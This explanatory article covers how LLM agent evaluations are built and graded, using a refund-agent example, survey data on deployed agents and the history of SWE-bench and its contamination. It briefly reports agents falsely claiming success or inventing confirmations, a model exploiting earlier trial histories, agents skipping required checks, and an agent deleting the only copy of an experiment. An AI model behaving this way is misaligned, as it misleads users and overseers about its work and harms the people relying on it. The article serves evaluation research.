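# Evaluating LLM agents: how test tasks are built, how long runs are graded and why shortcuts fail

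## What an agent evaluation consists of and why it is slow to build

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step, the model selects an action, such as a database search or a computer command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next action. This loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or steps. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, operate web pages and analyse data, and a single job can take hundreds of steps.

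Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks with success criteria set in advance and checking how well it meets them. A benchmark is a published set of such tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare agents. A trustworthy test can take months to build, whereas a developer can often put together the agent itself in days, because the model already exists and the rest is a page of instructions and some connections to other software.

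### Why one good demonstration proves little

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refunds. A developer writes the instructions, adds the shop's refund policy and connects the model to six tools for verifying a customer's identity, looking up an order, reading the policy, issuing a refund, sending an email and passing the case to staff. The developer then poses as a customer with a broken kettle, and the agent issues a refund.

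The shop learns from the demonstration that the agent can make a refund, but learns almost nothing about how often it will. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will probably pass the demonstration and then fail about ten of the next hundred customers. Even an agent that succeeds only half the time has a 50% chance of passing.

An LLM's output varies between runs, so the same request can end differently on a second try. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task of two benchmarks, turning off the models' adjustable randomness wherever the provider allowed it. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores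 only 0.36 on it. Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures an agent's ability, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, measures its consistency. At a success rate of 75% per attempt, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 four times on each retail task of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It solved 92% of the tasks at least once and 58% all four times. Pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but customer service needs consistency because each customer gets only one attempt.

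The next hundred customers will also ask for things the developer did not. Some will want a refund for half an order, and others will ask for one after the deadline. Wording alone can matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled deliberate tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone rephrased the instruction.

### The refund agent from instruction to grade

The shop needs tests to find out how often the agent gets refunds right. The usual terms for the parts of these tests come largely from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

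A task is one test case, consisting of an instruction, a starting environment and a success criterion. In the kettle example, the instruction is a customer's message saying that the kettle arrived cracked and asking for a refund. The starting environment is a copy of the shop's database in which this customer's order of a kettle for $48 and two mugs for $20 arrived twelve days ago. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods for thirty days, once the agent has checked the customer's identity. The criterion is that the database ends with $48 refunded for the kettle and no other change.

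Each attempt at the task is called a trial. The shop runs several trials and starts each from a fresh copy of the database, because anything left over from one trial can affect the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the saved history of earlier trials.

The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. In a good trial, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, issues a refund of $48 and writes that the money is on its way. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, here the contents of the shop's database. A grader is whatever decides the score. For the kettle refund, the grader can be a short program that compares the outcome with the criterion.

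"Harness" refers to two kinds of software around the model. An agent harness gives the model its tools and runs its steps, while an evaluation harness sets up the environment, starts the trials and runs the graders. A test always measures a model together with its agent harness. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Failure as a Process*, 2026) compared seven models in three agent harnesses and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of a set of command-line tasks in one harness and 40% in another.

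Before any agent takes the test, somebody should also write a reference solution, a known correct answer. For the kettle refund, this is a series of tool calls that leaves the right refund in the database. If the grader rejects the reference solution, either the task or the grader is broken.

### What the agent reports and what the database holds

An agent's closing message is poor evidence that the job is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that reported a refund of $686 to a customer's card when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. The labels are based on the wording of the closing message, but a manual check of 200 labels agreed with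 91.5% of them. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the current state, the share was 3%. Only one set of tasks gave the customer this ability, so the study cannot establish whether it caused the lower share.

The agent may also act on its own false report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a booking task in which an agent pressed the Pay button and reported a confirmation message that had not appeared. It then reported seeing reservation details, which had not appeared either, and entered them in a calendar. Cao and colleagues noticed a simpler failure in GPT-5, which sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never made the tool call.

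For the kettle, then, the grader has to look in the refunds table.

### Programs, language models and people as graders

A program that reads that table costs almost nothing to run and returns the same result every time, and when a result looks odd, a developer can find out why. But it accepts only what its author foresaw. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked down the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. A program is also little use for judging whether the email to the customer was clear and polite.

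An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, can assess the email. It can read free text, recognise a right answer in an unexpected form and grade thousands of trials. But it costs more than a program, its verdicts can change from one run to the next, and people have to compare its grades with their own before relying on it.

A model used as a judge can also be misled by the same confident message that misleads the customer. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, using five kinds of prompt. The score was the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges rated runs with confident language as more complete, whether or not the runs had succeeded. All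 five models date from 2025 or earlier. They saw the text of the run but not the final database, so the result is a reason for caution about judging from the conversation alone.

LLM judges seem to do better with narrower questions. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the policy, the correct answer and the whole run, and asked about specific kinds of violation. They checked 150 of the errors it reported and confirmed 89%. This measures how often GPT-5 raised false alarms, but not how many violations it missed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) lists small policy breaches buried in long text among the errors that LLM judges typically overlook.

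Evaluators check the other graders against human judgment. A domain expert, someone who has worked in the field, can see that a refund was a mistake even though it was technically allowed. But experts are expensive and slow, and they disagree with each other. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had two people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the differences.

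Most evaluations therefore mix the three. Anthropic recommends using programs wherever they are sufficient, LLM judges where the work needs flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the other two. In its example of a refund test, a program checks that the refund went through, and an LLM judge scores the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation.

### Task validity and outcome validity

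A shop that sees its agent pass 80% of a test will conclude that the agent can handle refunds. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for that conclusion. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure.

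Outcome validity is easy to lose in the kettle task. If the developer writes a grader that looks for any completed refund on the order, an agent that refunds all $68, mugs included, passes. This is a false pass, because the grader reports success although the agent did not do the task. Suppose the developer then requires exactly one entry of $48. Another agent refunds the kettle in two entries, $40 for the price and $8 for the tax, which the shop's accounts allow. The customer gets the right sum but the grader reports failure, which is a false fail.

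Zhu and colleagues recommend that a database check accept every end state a successful agent could produce, and that it cover both the parts that should change and the parts that should not. A better grader for the kettle task adds up the refunds for that item and compares the rest of the database with the original copy.

Task validity can fail even when the grader works perfectly. If a customer asks for a refund after ninety days and the policy requires the agent to refuse, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that crashes on its first step also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without having read the policy. Requiring a reply that gives the reason for the refusal closes this shortcut. A task can also have the opposite fault and be impossible, for example when the policy requires a photograph of the damage but the agent has no tool for opening photographs. Zhu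 and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

### Why long runs are harder to grade

A grader can compare a single answer with a key, but a run of fifty steps seldom has just one key because several routes can be right. The refund agent may read the policy before or after it looks up the order, and it may ask the customer a question or find the answer itself. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

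Errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time, and the chance of success drops below one half at step 69. With 99.9% reliability, a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, and the chance doesn't drop below one half until step 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once steps are already reliable, a small further gain makes much longer tasks possible.

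The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but real agents violate both assumptions. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step that followed a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer-use tasks. After a wrong step, those rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. When errors cluster like this, more runs are error-free than if errors were independent with the same average frequency, and the remaining runs contain more errors.

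Agents also often recover from mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Recovery depends heavily on the feedback the environment gives. Rahman and colleagues report that software agents, which get failing tests and error messages, still solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. The 37% figure is therefore a reason to expect trouble on long tasks, but it is a poor predictor of how any particular agent will perform.

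Long runs are hard to grade because a mistake can occur many steps before its effect is visible. Zhao and colleagues had people examine 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. The error that caused the failure typically came at step 7, and the first sign of it appeared about ten steps later. One agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, failed without an error message, and built a website in the wrong place before a command returned an error at step 23.

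*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief, and that the agents acted on it in only 7. An LLM annotated the runs and no human checked its labels, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. LLM judges do not yet read long runs reliably. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of them.

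An agent can also reach the right result by a wrong process. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check and sends $48 to the right card. The database ends up correct, but an agent that skips the check could later send money to a thief. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. In their τ-bench trials, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the type of task, contained at least one violation. They count an unanswered question the same as a forbidden transaction, so these figures overstate the number of serious cases. Rahman and colleagues describe one serious case, in which an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

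This is in tension with the advice to grade the result rather than the steps the agent took to reach it. A workable compromise is to list the few steps that are required or forbidden, such as the identity check, and leave the agent free in everything else. Anthropic's refund example does much the same by requiring calls to the tools for identity, refund and confirmation. Someone who knows how the refund desk works has to decide which steps to list.

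### What the shop has to make by hand

The agent itself needed a rented model, a page of instructions, a policy that the shop already had, six tools that mostly wrap existing functions, and an agent harness, which the shop could take off the shelf. Its evaluation needs more, and most of it does not exist yet:

- Tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50, drawn from real failures. They must include requests that the agent should refuse, or the highest score may go to an agent that refunds everybody.
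- An environment, with invented customers, orders and dates that fit together, tools that behave like the real ones without moving real money, and a way to reset everything after each trial.
- Criteria of success for every task, clear enough that two domain experts working separately would reach the same verdict. Writing them brings out questions that the policy never settled, such as whether the thirty days run from dispatch or from delivery.
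- A reference solution for every task, which someone has run through the grader.
- Checked grades. People have to read trajectories, grade them and compare their verdicts with the grader's, and do it again whenever the grader changes. Zhao and colleagues judged that labelling their 1,794 runs entirely by hand, more than 63,000 steps, would cost too much, so a model drafted the labels and two people reviewed them against the full run.

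The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, began building its evaluation system when the product was already widely used. Anthropic reports that the work took three months.

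## How companies that deploy agents check them

Companies often deploy agents without building the kind of evaluation that the refund shop needs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users. Fifteen had no benchmark set, which the researchers define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams tried new versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the running system.

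### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed agents

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in full production and six were in a final pilot. Their tasks included preparing insurance approvals, exploring chemical data and diagnosing failures in computer systems. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and at least three researchers coded the notes independently.

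A separate online survey drew 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most percentages depend on far fewer answers.

| What the teams reported | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmark set | 75% | 20 (interviews) |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
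| An LLM judge checks it | 52% | 31 |
| Programmed rules check it | 42% | 31 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 |
| The company's own employees are the main users | 52% | 67 |

In human checking, domain experts, operators or users confirm that the agent's output is right. During development, experts help write test cases and judge the agent's answers. Once the agent is live, it often only proposes actions, which a person then approves or carries out.

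All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges paired them with human reviewers. Two teams have the judge give every response a confidence score. An expert then reviews the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The sample is a sensible precaution because Advani found that confident wording misleads LLM judges.

Of the five teams that had a benchmark set, one wrote it from scratch with labels from experts. The other four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams in quite different fields had arrived at much the same routine. They start with a few questions and known good answers, collect questions from users, and have experts review each addition.

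### Why test data is hard to get

Regulated fields have little public data, so a team has to pay experts to produce its own. Two teams, one of them automating insurance claims, spent months collecting and labelling examples. Another team builds communication agents and adapts the tools and dialogue to each client, so a test set for one client would be of little use for the next. Teams in this position rely on client feedback and live comparisons instead.

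Even with good examples, a team may be unable to tell quickly whether the agent got a new case right. A program can read the shop's refunds table a second after the run ends, but the insurance agent's mistakes come to light only through their consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. By then the agent may have handled many similar cases in the same way. Agents that write software are the exception, because developers know within minutes whether the code compiles and passes its tests.

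### How weak checks keep agents on a short lead

If a program can't check whether a run went well, a person has to. Because people can review only a limited amount of work, companies usually stop the agent after a few steps. This also limits how far errors can build up. If each step is 99% reliable, a stretch of ten steps is free of errors about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a hundred steps. A reviewer who looks only at the latest result could still miss a mistake, because in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the first sign of trouble typically came about ten steps after the mistake.

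Teams also restrict what the agent may do. Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates system failures, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, but engineers make the changes. Sixteen teams set the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it can decide how to proceed only within each step.

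Only one team let its agent explore without a preset plan. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real environment, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass automatic tests. A program could check this agent's work, which fits the idea that weak verification limits autonomy, but this is only one case. The teams also limited their agents' steps because problems were complex, plans were unpredictable and users were waiting for an answer. Pan and colleagues offer the lack of quick checks only as a possible explanation for the heavy reliance on people.

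### How far the figures can be trusted

With 31 answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way from chance alone. The sample is also far from random. The researchers started from their own professional contacts, could interview only people whose company policies allowed it, and spoke mostly to teams in the Americas. They advertised the survey on social media and at events linked to UC Berkeley. The main figures also leave out agents that never reached a pilot or that companies had withdrawn. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, which seems right.

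Later surveys found similar results. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with ties to a startup accelerator between December 2025 and January 2026. Three had a structured test set with automatic grading, and seven had no explicit criteria. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that an updated version was better than the last one, and two reported none. These companies are small and mostly young, so the results may not apply to banks or hospitals.

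*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a larger and later survey, with 1,048 respondents. Of these, 61% used manual review or "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and judges it by feel, 41% used LLM judges, 27% used sets of test cases with known good answers, and 11% had no formal process. The lower figure for LLM judges does not show a decline since 2025, because Yaron asked about AI outputs in general, and roughly two-thirds of the respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people. Yaron works for an investment firm, Amplify, which ran the survey with the software companies Notion and Vercel.

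The same survey suggests that agents are getting more freedom while people still do most of the checking by hand. In Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, the share of agent users whose agents could change data rose from 52% in 2025 to 90% in 2026. Most of them still required a person to be involved, but 25% let agents change data without approval. Yaron reports that 73% used human approvals to control their agents and only 32% ran automatic tests before an action took effect.

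LangChain's survey report, *State of Agent Engineering*, gives rates of use of 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for LLM judges. LangChain sells evaluation software, and its customers are probably more likely than other developers to answer its survey, so these figures are weak evidence of how companies in general check their agents.

### The procedure Anthropic recommends

Anthropic published its guide to building evaluations in January 2026. The advice is based on Anthropic's own products and its customers' experience rather than on controlled comparisons, but it is unusually concrete.

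A team should start early. The 20 to 50 real failures it begins with can be enough, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If new instructions raise the pass rate from 40% to 80%, 20 more of the 50 tasks pass, and the improvement is clear without statistical analysis. A gain of two percentage points is only one task and could easily be luck, so a mature agent needs a larger and harder set. Test cases are also easier to write early on, when they follow naturally from the product's requirements. A team that starts late has to work out from the live system what was supposed to count as success.

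The team can take its first tasks from whatever the developers already try by hand before a release. If the agent is live, the team can find more in the bug tracker and the support queue, and should begin with the failures that hurt users most. For the refund shop, a complaint from a customer whose half-order was refunded in full would become a task with its own copy of the database.

The two domain experts who have to agree on the verdict should also be able to do the task themselves. Everything the grader checks must be clear from the instruction. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, a good agent can fail because it saved the script somewhere else.

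A reference solution catches some of these faults before any agent takes the test. Anthropic has also found that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Faults in grading and task descriptions, along with a restrictive agent harness, once kept a Claude model's score on the benchmark CORE-Bench below half of what it later reached.

The test set also needs cases in which the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that require a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic revised both the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right.

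The agent in the test should work much like the one customers use. Trials that each start from a clean environment may still share the same limits. If ten trials run on a machine with too little memory, all ten may fail for that reason, and the team could mistake one equipment fault for ten failures by the agent.

Anthropic suggests partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that stops after the greeting. Partial credit helps developers see this progress, even though the task is still incomplete. An LLM judge should score each quality separately and be allowed to answer "Unknown" when evidence is missing, so that it doesn't make up a verdict.

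People then have to read trajectories, because a failed trial may contain a real mistake or a valid solution that the grader rejected, and the score alone doesn't show which. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the runs. This is probably the step a busy team will be most tempted to skip, because the graders already produce scores.

Agent tests need updating after the first results. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks, those tasks can no longer measure improvement, but they can still reveal when a change breaks something that used to work. Anthropic moves such tasks into a regression suite, which developers run continuously, and writes harder ones to replace them. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single attempts at coding problems and missed the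 gains on longer work, so it had to build a new set of agent tests. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the shared testing software, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks.

### Descript and Bolt

Descript tests whether its video-editing agent avoids breaking the project, does what the user asked, and does it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges now grade them using criteria the product team wrote, and people periodically check the judges. Descript keeps separate sets of tests for quality and regressions.

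*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript's engineers build tests from real user projects and rerun them whenever the model changes. The results cover quality, cost, speed and errors, and arrive in less than six hours. The engineers also use signs of dissatisfaction among real users to guide further development.

Bolt started later and spent three months on a system with several kinds of grader. One program examines the generated code without running it, other agents open the finished apps in a browser and try them out, and LLM judges assess whether the agent followed instructions. Trying out the apps can reveal faults that examining the code misses, such as a button that does nothing.

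Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose models these companies use, and neither compares the product before and after. They show that a product team can build such a system, but not how much the team gained from it. Anthropic also claims that a team with good tests can adopt a new model in days while competitors spend weeks testing. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells new models and benefits when customers adopt them quickly.

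### Getting by without a test set

Many teams would say they can do without most of these checks for a while, and Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that teams get surprisingly far by testing manually, using their own product and trusting their intuition. Anthropic first developed Claude Code, its coding agent, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added tests later, first for narrow matters such as brevity and file edits, then for more complex behaviors such as writing needlessly elaborate code.

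The people who built Claude Code had the advantage of being the kind of people who use it. Ankur Goyal told the podcaster Aakash that engineers who build coding tools have relatively good intuition about what other engineers want. This concession carries some weight because Goyal sells evaluation software. The insurance team lacks this advantage, since a programmer who reads a medical file will rarely notice that the agent has misjudged it.

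van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, defend informal checks on broader grounds. They interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on LLMs, many of them without an agent, between February and May 2025. Their view is that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to models whose output varies and to qualities that are hard to define, such as whether a maths story holds a child's attention. They want teams to make this judgment more systematic and keep it. They also found that some teams collected plenty of results and could not act on them, because nobody could tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. More test cases alone won't fix that. The team has to be able to change one part at a time and run the same cases again.

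Live users can also provide evidence that invented tasks can't. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares results it cares about, such as how many customers finish what they came to do. But this takes time and traffic. Suppose the refund shop wants to detect an improvement from 90% to 92% in correctly handled requests. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 3,200 customers in each group, which takes about two months at 100 requests a day. The company can also test only those changes it is willing to release, and the results give little indication of why one version did better.

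Production monitoring, which tracks errors and other measures in the live system, shows how the agent behaves with real customers at full scale. But the logs don't include the correct answer. If they show that the agent refunded $68, someone still has to work out that it owed the customer $48. User feedback can reveal some of these errors, as well as problems that nobody expected. However, it is sparse and skewed towards severe failures, and users seldom explain what went wrong. Both methods find problems only after customers have encountered them.

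Anthropic says the breaking point comes after launch, once the product has started to grow. Users report that the agent feels worse since the last change, and the team can only guess whether they are right. It fixes one complaint and causes another without noticing. The 19 companies that told Lu and colleagues they had little or no confidence in their updates seem to be in a similar position. The breaking point comes sooner when mistakes have serious consequences or when developers cannot judge the agent's work themselves.

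Companies that have a test set still need the other methods. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier, where customers set up their own agents to automate office work, turns user feedback into repeatable tests. Wilinski and Balocco also found that narrow tests can mislead a team choosing a model, and they leave the final decision to real users.

Claude Code itself supplied a sharper example in the spring of 2026, when it got worse for some users and neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem at first. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers trace the complaints to three changes:

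- On March 4 they lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 they released a change that should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. The bug got through code reviews, several kinds of automatic test and internal use, and the engineers needed more than a week to find it.
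- On April 16 they added an instruction to keep messages short. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm. Afterwards the engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of these showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on April 20.

User reports exposed the problems slowly. Complaints began in early March, but engineers at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, partly because each change affected different users at different times. Engineers needed a broader set of tests to measure the damage from the short-message instruction. Internal use was a weaker safeguard than it seemed because many employees ran a different version from the public one. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and having more staff use the exact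 public version.

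## SWE-bench and its successors: tasks taken from existing software projects

The developers of a coding agent can avoid much of the manual work that the refund shop faces, because the history of any large software project already contains problems that people have reported, solved and tested. SWE-bench (SWE stands for "software engineering"), published in 2023, turned 2,294 of these problems into a benchmark. In 2024 OpenAI had developers review most of the tasks and discarded about two-thirds of those reviewed. OpenAI stopped using the cleaned-up version in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after judging about 30% of the successor's public tasks to be broken.

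### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code in a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing software. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes a report, called an issue. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers discuss and merge into the code if they approve. The pull request often includes tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result.

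For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing or where the software failed to install or run.

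Each surviving pull request supplies a complete task. The issue is the instruction, and the repository before the fix is the starting environment. The human fix, often called the gold patch, is the reference solution, and the tests are the grader. The agent reads the issue and edits the code without seeing the tests. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the human fix changes 33 lines.

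The grader runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check whether the agent solved the problem. One task concerns a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that same expression and checks the answer.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the agent broke something that used to work. The median task has 51 of them.

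An agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. About 60% of the tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, so only one test checks whether the agent fixed the problem.

Jimenez and colleagues point out that this method works on any Python repository with little human effort. It also provides the check that Anthropic recommends, since every reference solution has already passed its grader. But that check doesn't show whether the grader accepts other correct solutions, or whether the issue contains enough information to find any correct solution. The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

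The first scores were so low that these faults hardly mattered. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose which files it saw and it had to write the change in one go, so it wasn't working as an agent.

### The review of 2024

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks were lowering the scores. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a review by 93 Python developers, which OpenAI ran with the SWE-bench team. Three developers independently rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, scoring from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale.

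A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows what the reviewers were looking for. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, so an agent that made it work would fail their test. The test checks for a warning with an exact wording, including the two version numbers between which the change would happen, and the developers settled that wording in a discussion that the agent cannot see.

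In more than 5,000 individual reviews, the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults. It then selected 500 of the remaining 540 or so, favoring the hardest, and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. A larger share of easy tasks could explain some of that gain, but success rates also rose within each level of difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks. The strict rule probably removed some sound tasks too, which OpenAI accepted in order to be more confident in the rest.

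Reviewers mainly searched for false fails. The two rating questions covered vague issue descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions. Reviewers could report tests that would accept incorrect ones only in a free-text field.

### What the first review missed

By early 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, just six points higher than half a year before. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

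In 49 of the 82, the tests were too strict because they required details of the human fix that weren't in the issue. One example is pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. According to the issue, these diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. An agent could add the missing information in many ways. The human developer wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file loads this function by name in one of its first lines. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an error before running any test in the file, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

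In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad because they covered work that the description left out. The task sympy-18199 concerns a function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. For example, 289 is 17 × 17, so x = 0 solves x⁵ = 289 mod 17. The issue describes only this bug, but the human developer's pull request fixed three issues at once, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI's models often made the requested correction but failed the tests for the other two.

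The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 did not solve them every time. Faulty tasks are much more likely to end up in that group, which is also why Anthropic advises suspecting the task when a strong model keeps failing it. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the faulty share of the whole 500-task benchmark would be 16.4%. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved every time, including any with tests so weak that they accept almost anything.

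### Contamination and how OpenAI looked for it

A model can pass a task like pylint-4551 if it saw the answer during training. The SWE-bench repositories are public, and many companies train their models on public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on older tasks with their results on tasks from that year, and found little difference for most models. But the models solved fewer than one task in twenty, so even a large effect would have been hard to detect.

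OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests use a new option, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the option was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from a model's training data would therefore not fix the problem, because coding models are supposed to learn the later history of popular projects.

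OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash more systematically. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it remembered. It could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people read the examples OpenAI published.

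All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described the issue, which involved usernames that end in a line break, and reproduced the exact replacement code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and reproduced a comment from the old code word for word.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material. They are weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, because OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks or an estimate of how many points they added to scores. It did report that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, which is plausible given tests like those for pylint-4551.

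### SWE-bench Pro

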